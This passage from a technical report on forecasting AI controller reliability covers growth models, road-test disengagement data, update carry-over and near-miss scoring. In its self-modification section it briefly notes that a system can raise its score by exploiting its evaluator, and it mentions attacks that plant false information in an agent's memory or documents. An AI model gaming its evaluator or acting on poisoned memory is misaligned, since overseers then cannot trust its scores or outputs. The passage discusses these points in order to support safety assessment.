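Here η sets the scale and β sets the trend. Failures become rarer over time if β is below 1 and more frequent if it is above 1. On a graph with logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with slope β, so two points are enough to draw it. The example fleet had 60 handovers by 50 site-years and 126 by 150, which gives a slope of ln(126/60) ÷ ln(150/50) = 0.675. The fitted curve is N(t) = 60(t/50)^0.675. It gives 95.8 handovers by 100 site-years, and the fleet had 96.

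The rate on this curve is β × N(t)/t, which is 0.57 handovers per site-year today and still 0.27 at year 30. It falls slowly because each doubling of exposure cuts it by only a fifth. The operators should expect about 470 more handovers. If they had logged the exact exposure tᵢ at each of the n handovers, they could use the standard estimate β = n ÷ Σ ln(T/tᵢ), where T is the total exposure. Its standard error is about β/√n, or 0.06. Even if a power law is the right curve, this uncertainty means the forecast could be anywhere from roughly 330 to 660 handovers.

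The Goel-Okumoto model assumes a fixed number of faults, a, each equally likely to show itself, at a rate b:

N(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt)), with failure rate ab × exp(−bt)

Every repair removes the same amount of risk. The rate falls exponentially towards zero, and the system eventually runs out of faults.

In the Musa-Okumoto model, each repair instead cuts the remaining rate by the same fraction, so early repairs help most:

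N(t) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt), with failure rate λ₀ ÷ (1 + λ₀θt)

The starting rate is λ₀, and θ measures how much each repair helps. The rate still tends to zero, but slowly enough that failures never stop.

Littlewood and Verrall modelled the waiting times between failures. The rate before the i-th failure is uncertain and follows a gamma distribution, with a shape number α and a second number ψ(i) that grows with each repair, commonly as ψ(i) = β₀ + β₁i. The chance of running for a further t without the i-th failure is then:

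(ψ(i) ÷ (ψ(i) + t))ᵅ

This has the same form as the survival formula for a clean record under a gamma prior. Because the rate is random, the model allows some repairs to make the system worse, as long as the system improves on average.

All four models fit the example fleet's three counts acceptably, but their forecasts are very different:

| Model | Rate now, per site-year | Handovers in years 4–6 | Rate at year 30 | Further handovers by year 30 |
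|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 0.46 | 42 | 0.00002 | 63 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 0.50 | 57 | 0.07 | about 217 |
| Littlewood-Verrall | 0.53 | 67 | 0.17 | about 355 |
| Power law | 0.57 | 75 | 0.27 | 470 |

The Goel-Okumoto model fits worst. It gives 58, 40 and 28 handovers for the three periods, while the fleet had 60, 36 and 30, but chance could easily produce a mismatch of that size. Three years of data aren't enough to show which curve is right, and the thirty-year forecast varies more than sevenfold depending on the curve chosen.

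### Comparing models on past predictions

Littlewood and Strigini warn that no growth model is accurate in every situation and that users can't pick the best one in advance. They advise running several models on the same system and tracking how accurately each one predicts. At each point in the record, the user fits every model to the data so far, predicts the next failure and compares the prediction with what happened.

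As a crude check on the example fleet, we can fit the models to the first 100 site-years only. The power law then predicts 30 handovers in the next 50 site-years, Musa-Okumoto predicts 26 and Goel-Okumoto 22. The actual number was 30. If the expected number were really 22, a count of 30 or more would still occur about one time in twenty, so this is only mild evidence against Goel-Okumoto.

More data makes the comparison much sharper. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's tests. After each disengagement, they predicted how many miles the cars would drive before the next. Waymo had published only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated the exercise to see whether the placement affected the results.

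To check for bias, they first noted, for each prediction, the probability the model had given to the next failure coming at least as soon as it did. If a model is well calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many small values mean that failures keep arriving sooner than forecast, so the model is too optimistic. A user can then recalibrate the model by correcting its next forecast according to the pattern of its past errors.

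To compare the overall accuracy of two models, they took each prediction and divided the probability density one model gave the observed gap by the density the other gave it, then multiplied these ratios together. If one model consistently gives the outcome twice the density the other does, the product passes 1,000 after ten predictions.

Goel-Okumoto's predictions for Waymo's cars were too optimistic and Littlewood-Verrall's too pessimistic, while Musa-Okumoto's were the best calibrated. After recalibration, four of the five plotted models gave roughly similar medians of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Goel-Okumoto remained an optimistic outlier and was less accurate than the others over the last hundred or so events. The best model may change as more data comes in, as has happened in previous applications.

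These tests check only predictions of the time to the next failure, so a model can do well on hundreds of them and still be badly wrong about year 30. The forecast also assumes that future use resembles past use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knows how to convert a growth forecast for one environment to another. A forecast based on the example fleet's 50 sites would not cover a new site on a very different grid.

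### Diminishing returns

Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the limits of debugging with test data from a command and control system. After each batch of failures and repairs, they used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 |
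| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 |

Test time rose almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. If the trend continued, a further tenfold improvement would take about eighty times as much testing as the team had already done.

The explanation is that faults differ in how often they cause failures. A fault that causes failures often will probably show up early, and removing it helps a great deal. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once every 5,000 years of execution.

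Such faults can greatly raise a fleet's lifetime risk. Suppose the example fleet's controller has a single fault that causes a catastrophe once in 5,000 site-years on average. The fault would have a 97% chance of causing no catastrophe in the first 150 site-years, but over the full 1,500 it would give the fleet a 26% lifetime risk, far above the 1% target. The handover curve could still fall as it does now, because the operators would be finding and fixing other faults.

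### A worst-case bound

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, present a bound that doesn't require choosing a curve. Consider one fault that causes failures at a rate λ. The chance that it is still hidden after exposure T is exp(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λ × exp(−λT). If λ is large, engineers have probably found the fault already. If λ is tiny, the fault hardly matters. The worst value is in between, at λ = 1/T, where the contribution is 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. For a system that started with N faults:

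expected failure rate after exposure T ≤ N/(eT)

The bound falls only in inverse proportion to exposure. To have a 90% chance of running for a year without failure, a system that started with ten faults might need up to 37 years of prior operation and repair.

It is also a useful check on the growth models. The Goel-Okumoto fit implies that the example fleet's controller started with 189 faults. If some of those faults are harder to find than others, the handover rate at year 30 could be as high as 0.046 per site-year, nearly 2,000 times the Goel-Okumoto forecast. The power law's forecast of 0.27 would require at least 1,100 faults at the start. An engineer who knows how the controller was built may have an opinion about which fault count is more plausible.

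The bound assumes that the pattern of use stays the same, that each fault adds separately to the failure rate, and that engineers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure, without affecting the others. If they need d failures to fix each fault, the bound becomes Nd/(eT). Real faults usually have very different rates, so few have the worst-case rate. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* derives a less pessimistic bound for fault rates that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

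The formula does not limit the present danger from the fleet's catastrophic faults. With one such fault and 150 site-years, it gives a bound of 0.0025 catastrophes per site-year, but this bound is on an average calculated before operation starts. The average includes the cases in which the fault has already caused a catastrophe and engineers have removed it. If the fleet started with such a fault and has had no catastrophe, the fault is still there, and its rate could be higher than the bound.

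### Repairs that fail

Most growth models assume perfect repairs, or treat bad ones as noise around an improving trend. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair which does nothing is easy to model because it adds only one probability. A repair that introduces a new fault is much harder to model, and there is no limit to how much damage it could do. They think the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the system for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused.

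This problem is worse for a learned controller. An engineer who corrects a line of conventional code can often say which functions it affects, but retraining a neural network on a situation it got wrong can unintentionally change its behaviour in others. Zhao and colleagues argue that the forecast that matters for safety is the one after the latest update, and that a growth model cannot reflect a bad update until the next failure.

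How long that takes depends on which events the model counts. The example fleet has about 28 handovers a year, or one every 13 days. If an update doubled that rate, the operators would probably notice within a few months, but if it doubled the rate of catastrophic failures, there might be no sign of it for decades.

### Evidence from AI systems

The best public data are the disengagement reports from the California road tests. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) fitted growth models to two years of these reports, which covered 479 disengagements by Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. The models multiplied a baseline rate, which could change over time, by the miles each car drove.

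The fitted rates fell for three of the companies. Waymo's went from about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.05 over the two years, and Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, but its early disengagements all came from two cars that had driven very little, so the starting figure is unreliable. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6.

The best formula also varied by company. For Waymo, three standard models fitted almost equally well, even though two of them imply that disengagements will eventually stop and the third, Musa-Okumoto, implies that they never will. Such models are also hard to tell apart for the example fleet, which has far fewer events. A flexible curve with no fixed formula fitted better than any of the three for every company except Zoox, but such a curve is of little use for predicting beyond the end of the data.

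In 2026, Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same record month by month, estimating a constant percentage change in each company's rate. They found extra month-to-month variation (overdispersion) in some companies' counts and corrected for it by multiplying each company's standard error by the square root of its dispersion figure. This raised Waymo's standard error from 0.011 to 0.016.

| Company | Slope (change in log rate per month) | Change per month | Approximate 95% range after correction |
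|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | −0.072 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | +0.008 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. Waymo's slope would amount to a drop of about 40% over the two years, but after the correction it is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is better to keep monitoring Waymo's cars than to report progress. Their method ignores differences between vehicles and can't separate better software from an easier mix of routes. Still, if two years and 2.7 million miles of Waymo's driving don't establish a trend in fairly common events, a short record from a power station or grid controller probably won't either.

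Growth models can also describe a system that engineers retrain during testing. Pan and colleagues summarise an experiment by Faddi and colleagues (2025), who trained an image classifier, attacked it with small, deliberately misleading changes to the images, and counted its errors as they retrained it. The growth model tracked the errors better when it included the learning rate, the mix of attacks and the size of the changes. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a second set of models from this work, which relate each rise or fall in test accuracy to the strength of the disruption and the effort to repair it. Accuracy could fall and recover during retraining, whereas the four growth models above have a rate that only falls, at least on average. The experiment measured errors on poisoned batches of images, so it is evidence that the method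 can work on a retrained model, but it doesn't estimate how quickly AI controllers improve in use.

Errors that set off other errors are a further difficulty. In a driverless car, fog can degrade a camera image, causing the software to miss a vehicle and corrupting its map of the surroundings. In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the usual models assume errors are independent, and that models that ignore such chains can underestimate the risk that the whole system fails. Their model separates errors that start in one stage from those passed on from an earlier one. They generated their data by injecting errors in a simulator, because public records rarely track an error through several stages.

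### A permanent floor

In most growth models, the failure rate approaches zero as testing continues. Hong and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI. An AI system depends more on its surroundings than conventional software does, and may make some errors that debugging cannot remove. They point to a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen, which adds two independent Poisson processes, one with a falling rate and one with a constant rate, so the total failure rate never drops below the constant one.

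We can fit a version of this to the example fleet by adding a constant c to the Goel-Okumoto rate:

N(t) = ct + a(1 − exp(−bt))

The result passes exactly through all three counts, with a floor of c = 0.56 handovers per site-year. Removable faults caused 32 of the 60 handovers in the first 50 site-years, 8 of the 36 in the next 50 and 2 of the 30 in the last 50. On this reading, the improvement is almost over, and the fleet should have about 757 more handovers by year 30, compared with 470 under the power law and 63 under Goel-Okumoto.

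An exact fit proves little here, because the formula has three adjustable numbers and the record has three counts. More years of operation would help distinguish the models. In years 4 to 6, the floor model predicts 85 handovers, which is easy to distinguish from Goel-Okumoto's 42 but not from the power law's 75. By year 10, the floor model and the power law would differ by about 39 handovers, roughly three times the variation expected from chance. The operators should therefore include both in any long forecast made today.

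A floor seems likely for a controller that works in a changing environment. Sensors sometimes give readings that fit two different situations equally well, and storms or unusual demand will keep producing conditions that were rare or absent in the training data. Engineers can lower the floor by changing the design, for example by adding a sensor, but they can't count on ordinary debugging to lower it. Catastrophic failures may also have a floor. A floor of 10⁻⁵ per site-year would be too low to detect in any realistic record, yet it would leave the fleet with a lifetime risk of 1.5% even if every removable fault were fixed.

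### From lesser failures to catastrophes

A fall in disengagements is poor evidence that a car is becoming safer, even when a model fits the trend well. Zhao and colleagues point out that some disengagements are harmless, as when a nervous driver takes over unnecessarily or the car brakes uncomfortably. Some dangerous moments go unlogged because neither the driver nor the car notices them. A company that wants a better figure can also reduce disengagements without making the car safer.

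The relationship can even reverse as a system improves. Human supervisors who rarely need to step in may pay less attention, trust the machine more and react later when it does fail. A simple safety monitor may also become less effective, because its success rate depends on which errors reach it. An updated controller may make fewer errors, but of a kind that the monitor handles less well.

Hong and colleagues provide a formula that makes the missing link explicit. They treat an AI system's failures as arising from several types of lesser event, each with its own chance of turning into a failure. Applied to catastrophes, it becomes:

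catastrophic failure rate = Σ (rate of lesser event j × probability that event j becomes a catastrophe)

A fall in lesser failures implies a proportional fall in catastrophes only if those probabilities and the mix of event types stay constant. The sum also has to include every route to a catastrophe. In the Austin school bus incident, for example, the car's software stayed in control throughout, so the incident would not have appeared in a log of handovers.

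Suppose the fleet's handovers are of two types. Sensor dropouts occur 0.5 times per site-year, and one in a million leads to a catastrophe. Misread emergencies occur 0.07 times per site-year, and one in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe, so they account for over 90% of the catastrophe rate. Engineers then halve the dropouts, but their update raises the rate of misread emergencies to 0.10 per site-year. The catastrophe rate rises by 37% even though total handovers fall by 39%.

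The probabilities can also change. On the power-law curve, the handover rate falls by a factor of 2.1 between now and year 30. If operators lose practice and become 2.1 times as likely to mishandle each handover, the catastrophe rate from this source won't fall.

The fleet's record puts only a loose limit on the probability of a catastrophe per handover. After 126 handovers without one, the 95% upper limit is 3/126, or about 1 in 42. To keep the risk from the next 470 handovers to 1%, the probability would have to be below about 1 in 47,000. Judging how close each handover came to a catastrophe can narrow that gap in a way that counting handovers can't. Pooling the few serious accidents with the many lesser events wouldn't help either, and Pan and colleagues warn against combining collisions with disengagements unless the model also accounts for severity.

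Zhao and colleagues suggest that a developer might be justified in using the trend for safety if it had a sound argument that every update makes hazardous failures less likely. Restricting how the system can learn and testing each version in simulation before release might support such an argument. Zhao and colleagues think nobody has yet found one and that it may not be feasible.

A more modest use of a growth forecast is as the prior for conservative Bayesian inference. The log would have to contain only hazardous events, with harmless takeovers removed and unnoticed dangers added. The model would also need a good record at the confidence level the assessor wants to use, such as 99%, and few people have tested growth models at that level. The example fleet has too little data for such a test. A model with correct 99% limits would be expected to miss only about once in 126 predictions, so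 we could hardly distinguish it from a model that was wrong twice as often.

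## When the system and its surroundings change

The calculations so far mostly assume that the example fleet's three-year record came from one controller in a stable world. That assumption won't hold for thirty years. The operator will retrain or replace the model, connect it to new tools and give it new permissions. Sensors will wear out, demand and weather will shift, attackers will find new methods, and the staff who take over in an emergency may get worse at it. Any of these can change the failure rate, and several can do so even if nobody changes the software.

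### How the rate moves

A software update that made Waymo's cars less safe around school buses led to a recall in 2025. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the company released software on August 20, 2025 with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, this feature treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this problem before the update.

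The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. They finished installing the fix on November 17, 89 days after the first release. Every recalled vehicle had the fault, which led to 12 citations and no collisions. There had been no sign of it in millions of miles on earlier releases. The fix removed only one cause of the failure, which happened again in the Austin incident in January after remote staff gave a wrong answer.

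New tools and permissions can cause problems even if the model stays the same. Pan and colleagues describe an example in which no single component has obviously failed. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it.

Drift is a change in the conditions a system operates in. Suppose the example fleet spends 1% of its time in severe storms, and its controller is 100 times as likely to fail in a storm as in normal weather. If storms become twice as common, the average failure rate rises by about half, even though the controller has not changed. Hardware ageing is more predictable than drift, because manufacturers have data on how sensors and switches wear out. But a worn sensor may give the controller readings unlike any in its training data.

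Attackers are harder to allow for because they look for inputs that make a system fail. A failure rate measured before any attacks is a poor predictor of the rate once they begin. Pan and colleagues cite attacks that plant false information in the documents or stored memory an AI agent relies on. An attack that works at one site in the example fleet would probably work at all fifty.

The clearest measurement of lost human skill comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors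 found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The study was not randomized, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, cites a prospective trial that found neither a loss nor a gain in skill.

Those doctors were still performing colonoscopies regularly, whereas a crew in the example fleet takes over from the AI about once every 21 months. The power-law forecast puts this at once every 44 months by year 30. That is too little practice to stay good at an emergency procedure, so the crews need drills, which also supply data for the estimate. If the drills are realistic, 300 in a row without a mistake would show at 95% confidence, by the 3/T rule, that crews mishandle fewer than one takeover in a hundred.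 That is six drills per site per year.

### Whether old evidence still counts

When the operator installs an update, the assessor has to decide how much weight to give the earlier record in assessing the new version. The strictest approach is to disregard it. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, note that under IEC 61508 past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this discards relevant information, because small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do.

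Suppose the example fleet has had an update at the start of each year. If each update resets the count, its 150 site-years become 50, and the 3/T limit rises from 0.02 to 0.06 catastrophic failures per site-year. Even after thirty years without an accident, the limit would be no lower than 0.06, because no version would ever have more than 50 site-years behind it. Just after an update, the fleet would have no record for the new version.

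A compromise is to discount old exposure by a fixed factor at each update. With a factor of one half, the fleet has 50 + 25 + 12.5 = 87.5 effective site-years. The factor is hard to justify, however. It assumes every update makes the old record slightly less relevant, whereas most real updates are harmless and a few are very bad. An assessor can find evidence about how often updates do harm, but it is unclear what evidence would show that a site-year on the old version should count as half of one on the new.

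A joint prior deals with this more directly by covering the old and new rates together. As in the earlier form of conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a confidence θ that the old version met its developers' goal, ε. The assessor then adds a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old. Zhao and colleagues derived the most pessimistic joint prior consistent with both statements, which leaves three possibilities:

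- Both versions exactly meet the goal ε, with probability θ + φ − 1.
- Both versions narrowly miss the required rate p, with probability 1 − θ.
- The old version was almost perfect and the new one narrowly misses p, with probability 1 − φ.

For small rates and clean records of length n_old and n_new, treating "almost perfect" as a rate of zero, this gives:

confidence that the new rate is below p = G ÷ [G + (1 − θ)·exp(−p(n_old + n_new)) + (1 − φ)·exp(−p·n_new)]

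where G = (θ + φ − 1)·exp(−ε(n_old + n_new))

The last term does not depend on the old version's safety record. However long that version ran safely, only operating the new one can reduce uncertainty about the update.

The table applies these options to the example fleet, counting its first two versions together as the old system. Every row assumes 90% prior confidence that the developers met their goal.

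| Treatment of the first 100 site-years (example fleet, invented) | Rate the fleet can claim at 95% confidence, per site-year |
|---|---|
| Count in full | 0.005 |
| Joint prior, 99% sure the new version is no worse | 0.006 |
| Halve at each update | 0.009 |
| Joint prior, 95% sure | 0.012 |
| Restart the count | 0.015 |
| Joint prior, 90% sure | 0.020 |

An assessor who is 90% sure that the update did no harm gets a worse result than one who discards the old record, because the restart row assumes a separate 90% confidence in the new version, based on its own design and tests. Under the joint prior, confidence in the new version comes only from its link to the old one. Salako and colleagues extend the method to assessors who can justify both beliefs, which would lower the rate in the 95% row from 0.012 to 0.009.

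Zhao and colleagues found the same effect for driverless cars. In their main example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

For the example fleet, even counting all operating experience, the failure rate that can be claimed is still about 750 times the target. The choice between these methods matters more for systems with looser requirements, where a few hundred failure-free site-years could be enough to show that the system meets them.

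### When good news about the old system misleads

A longer clean record for the old version can lower confidence in the new one. In the driverless-car example of Salako and colleagues, confidence in the new version rises until the old one has driven roughly 500 million clean miles, and then it falls. A record that long is strong evidence that the old version was almost perfect. In the worst-case prior, the new version misses its requirement when the old one was almost perfect, and nothing the assessor has said rules out that combination.

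Confidence does not fall under a stronger belief, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) call unconditional improvement in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. This is the belief that the new version is no worse than the old one with probability φ, whatever the old version's true failure rate. Evidence from the old version then keeps increasing confidence in the new one, but that confidence cannot exceed φ before the new version has run.

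Adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system could justify this belief. Unless the monitor itself introduces hazards, the new system should fail only in some of the situations where the old one failed. Retraining offers no such guarantee because its side effects are unpredictable.

Using the posterior for the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one can be optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse and so regards this as cautious. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*.

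A hypothetical protective system shows why. Suppose the old system fails on either one demand in 10,000 or one in ten, and the two are equally likely. The assessor gives the replacement the same odds and then sees it handle 100 demands correctly. A system that fails on one demand in ten would almost never do that, so the assessor nearly rules out that failure rate and expects a failure probability of about 0.0001. But if the old system failed on one demand in ten, the replacement might still fail on one in a hundred. It would be no worse than the old system, but a short test could miss the remaining fault, because the replacement would have a 37% chance of handling all 100 demands correctly. Allowing for this possibility gives an expected failure probability of 0.0028, about 27 times higher.

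The error is smaller for less extreme priors. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the old system has an expected failure probability of about one in 1,000, and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case figure for the new system is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Reusing the old system's distribution would give 0.9 × 10⁻⁵, about a third of that.

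Littlewood and colleagues also have encouraging results for systems that engineers can test quickly. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the updated one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure probability is 0.11 before any test and 0.00104 after 1,000 demands without a failure. A modest test can therefore remove most of the concern that an update was disastrous, though testing can never bring the worst case below 0.001 under those beliefs.

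### Moving to a new environment

The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment. φ is then the confidence that the new environment is no more demanding than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues cite the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket as a case where this belief was wrong. Engineers reused the platform in Ariane 5, where conditions turned out to be more demanding.

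Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely in autumn and winter and will now be driven in spring and summer. In their example, adverse situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and they use this difference to motivate 90% confidence that summer is no worse. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raises confidence in the summer requirement from 84% to 90%. They calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and that further winter driving adds less and less.

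Similar reasoning could support moving the example fleet to a milder climate, provided that storms cause the controller's failures. But a count of adverse situations would miss a hazard that exists only at the new site.

### What would justify a partial carry-over

Salako and colleagues list several grounds for believing that a new version is no worse than the old one, including a better development process, the removal of known defects and an added layer of protection. Operating the system under deliberately harsher conditions than it will meet in service can also support that belief. In each case, the remaining doubt should reflect how often similar changes have made systems worse. The engineers' intention to improve the system is weak evidence that the new version is no worse, as Waymo's August release shows.

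The example fleet has had only two updates. Even if both were harmless, the (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) formula gives a 75% probability that the next one will be harmless too. At 75%, the joint prior supports a rate of only 0.04 per site-year, so restarting the count would be better. The operator would need 18 harmless updates to reach 95% and 98 to reach 99%. It would also need a way to tell that each update was harmless, because a year without a catastrophe doesn't show that.

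The doubts also accumulate with each update. A system updated yearly for thirty years changes 29 times after its first version. To keep the chance that any of these changes is harmful below 1%, the chance for each must be below about 1 in 2,900. This limit is stricter than necessary if most harmful updates raise the failure rate only slightly, but the operator would have to show that. A sound case for carrying evidence over from one version to the next would therefore need a history of similar updates, a comparison of both versions on the same recorded situations, and an independent safety monitor that the update does not change.

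### Noticing a change

Records are useful for any of this only if they show which version was running. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, suggest logging each decision of a safety monitor with the software version, the inputs and the operating conditions. Someone then has to judge whether each decision was right, which is difficult when the monitor has intervened, because a safe stop doesn't prove that stopping was necessary. Engineers must reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. The type of error matters too, since braking for no reason is very different from missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad show that records without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

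*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how to feed such records back into an estimate. Engineers give each safety barrier a probability of working, based on tests before deployment. They update that probability with the barrier's successes and failures in service, then recalculate the risk for the whole system. Keeping records for each version also makes it easier to undo a bad update, because an earlier version's record applies again if the operator restores that version and the surroundings haven't changed.

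To detect a change quickly, operators can use a sequential test, which they check as each event arrives rather than at a fixed date. After an update, the example fleet's operators could watch for a doubling of the usual 28 handovers a year by keeping a running score:

score = (handovers since the update) × ln 2 − 28 × (years since the update)

The score is the natural logarithm of the record's probability under a doubled rate divided by its probability under an unchanged rate. With an alarm threshold of ln 20, or about 3.0, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If an update doubles the rate, the score takes about 16 weeks on average to reach the threshold, during which the fleet runs for 15 site-years on the bad update. Raising the threshold to ln 100 lowers the maximum chance of a false alarm to 1% but lengthens the average wait to about 24 weeks, or 23 site-years.

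Pan and colleagues recommend choosing a test according to the consequences of false alarms and late detection. For the example fleet, a false alarm might mean an unnecessary investigation and a temporary return to the old version. With 29 updates, the lower threshold would cause at most one or two false alarms over the fleet's life, which seems acceptable in exchange for a warning eight weeks earlier.

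This test would probably miss a smaller change, such as an update that raised the handover rate by 20%, because its score tends to fall unless the rate has risen by at least 44%. Operators could add a second test for smaller rises, but it would need much more data. Sequential tests are not useful for monitoring the catastrophe rate itself, because the first event they detected would be a catastrophe.

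### When to make a new estimate

A yearly review is too slow for a fleet that changes between reviews. Some changes also affect only part of the estimate:

| Change | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | The whole estimate, with a fresh argument for any carry-over |
| New tool or permission | Every route to a catastrophe that it opens, with no credit for past exposure |
| New type of site, or a shift in weather or demand | The average failure rate, using the new mix of situations |
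| Fewer staff, or worse results in drills | The chance that a handover fails |
| Successful attack on a similar system | The risk from attack, even if the fleet itself has had no incident |
| Hardware beyond its tested life | The rates for the affected parts and any failures they share |
| Alarm from a sequential test | The whole estimate, after limiting or reversing the latest change |

New permissions need particular care. If the example fleet's controller gains the power to disconnect a neighbouring grid, it had no chance to misuse that power during its 150 clean site-years. The estimate for this new route to failure has to start from zero site-years of evidence, even if the model is identical.

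### Systems that modify themselves

Some AI systems can use their own experience to make lasting changes to their parameters or procedures. Pan and colleagues propose treating each change the system keeps as a repair with its own version number. Engineers would record the configuration before and after the change, test the new one independently and compare its failures with those of the old one. A person would have to approve any consequential change. The tests need to be independent because a system can raise its score by exploiting how its evaluator works, and a real gain on one task can damage an older ability.

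Frequent self-modification is difficult to assess because it produces so many versions. If the example fleet's controller changed itself every day, each version would accumulate only 0.14 site-years of operation. Restarting the count of operating time, T, with each version would give a 3/T limit of about 22 catastrophic failures per site-year, which is too high to be useful. If the operator instead relied on no change ever being harmful, each of the nearly 11,000 daily changes over thirty years would need a chance of harm below about one in a million to keep the total under 1%. If the controller at each site modified itself separately, there would soon be fifty different controllers, each with only one site's record.

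The estimate for such a system would have to rest mostly on the parts that stay fixed. Pan and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions at an independent checkpoint that the agent cannot disable or alter. If engineers can show that this checkpoint blocks dangerous commands from any version of the controller, its record can carry over from one version to the next. But a modified controller may send kinds of commands that the checkpoint has never handled, so the operator should test the checkpoint against each new version before letting that version control a site. The operator should change the controller no faster than it can complete those tests.

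## Scoring near misses: the method and the reactor record

A near miss is an event that completed some of the steps leading to a catastrophic failure but not all of them. Near misses happen far more often than catastrophes, so engineers can use them to estimate the rate of an accident that has never happened. They break the accident into steps and count how often the early ones occur. For each near miss, they estimate the chance that the remaining steps would have followed. Adding up those chances gives an expected number of catastrophes, which they divide by the exposure:

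catastrophic failure rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ T

Here pᵢ is the chance that near miss i would have ended in catastrophe, and T is the exposure over which the near misses occurred. A hundred near misses, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, together count as one expected catastrophe, even if none of them did any harm.

### Concorde's burst tyres

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had never had a fatal accident until one crashed near Paris in July 2000. By a simple count of fatal crashes per flight, it went from the safest airliner to the most dangerous in one day. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter on estimating the chance of nuclear war, uses the crash to show how much information such a count leaves out. The accident had four steps:

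1. A tyre burst after hitting debris on the runway.
2. The burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank.
3. The leaking fuel caught fire.
4. The fire brought the plane down.

The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of subsonic airliners, and more than 10% of the failures pierced a fuel tank. The FAA's *Concorde Recommendations* (2022) includes the French investigators' finding that burst tyres were not improbable on Concorde but had never caused a fuel fire.

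Steps three and four need evidence from elsewhere. Hellman suggests starting with fuel leaks on subsonic airliners and supersonic military jets, then adjusting for differences in airflow and ignition sources. Suppose this had given a 5% chance that a leak would catch fire and a 50% chance that the fire would cause a crash. Each burst tyre would then have had a 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025 chance of causing a crash, or 1 in 400. The 5% and 50% are invented, but an analyst could have made real estimates before the crash.

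The earlier punctures also gave a little direct evidence about step three. If there had been ten, all without a fire, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a fire per puncture would still have been 26%.

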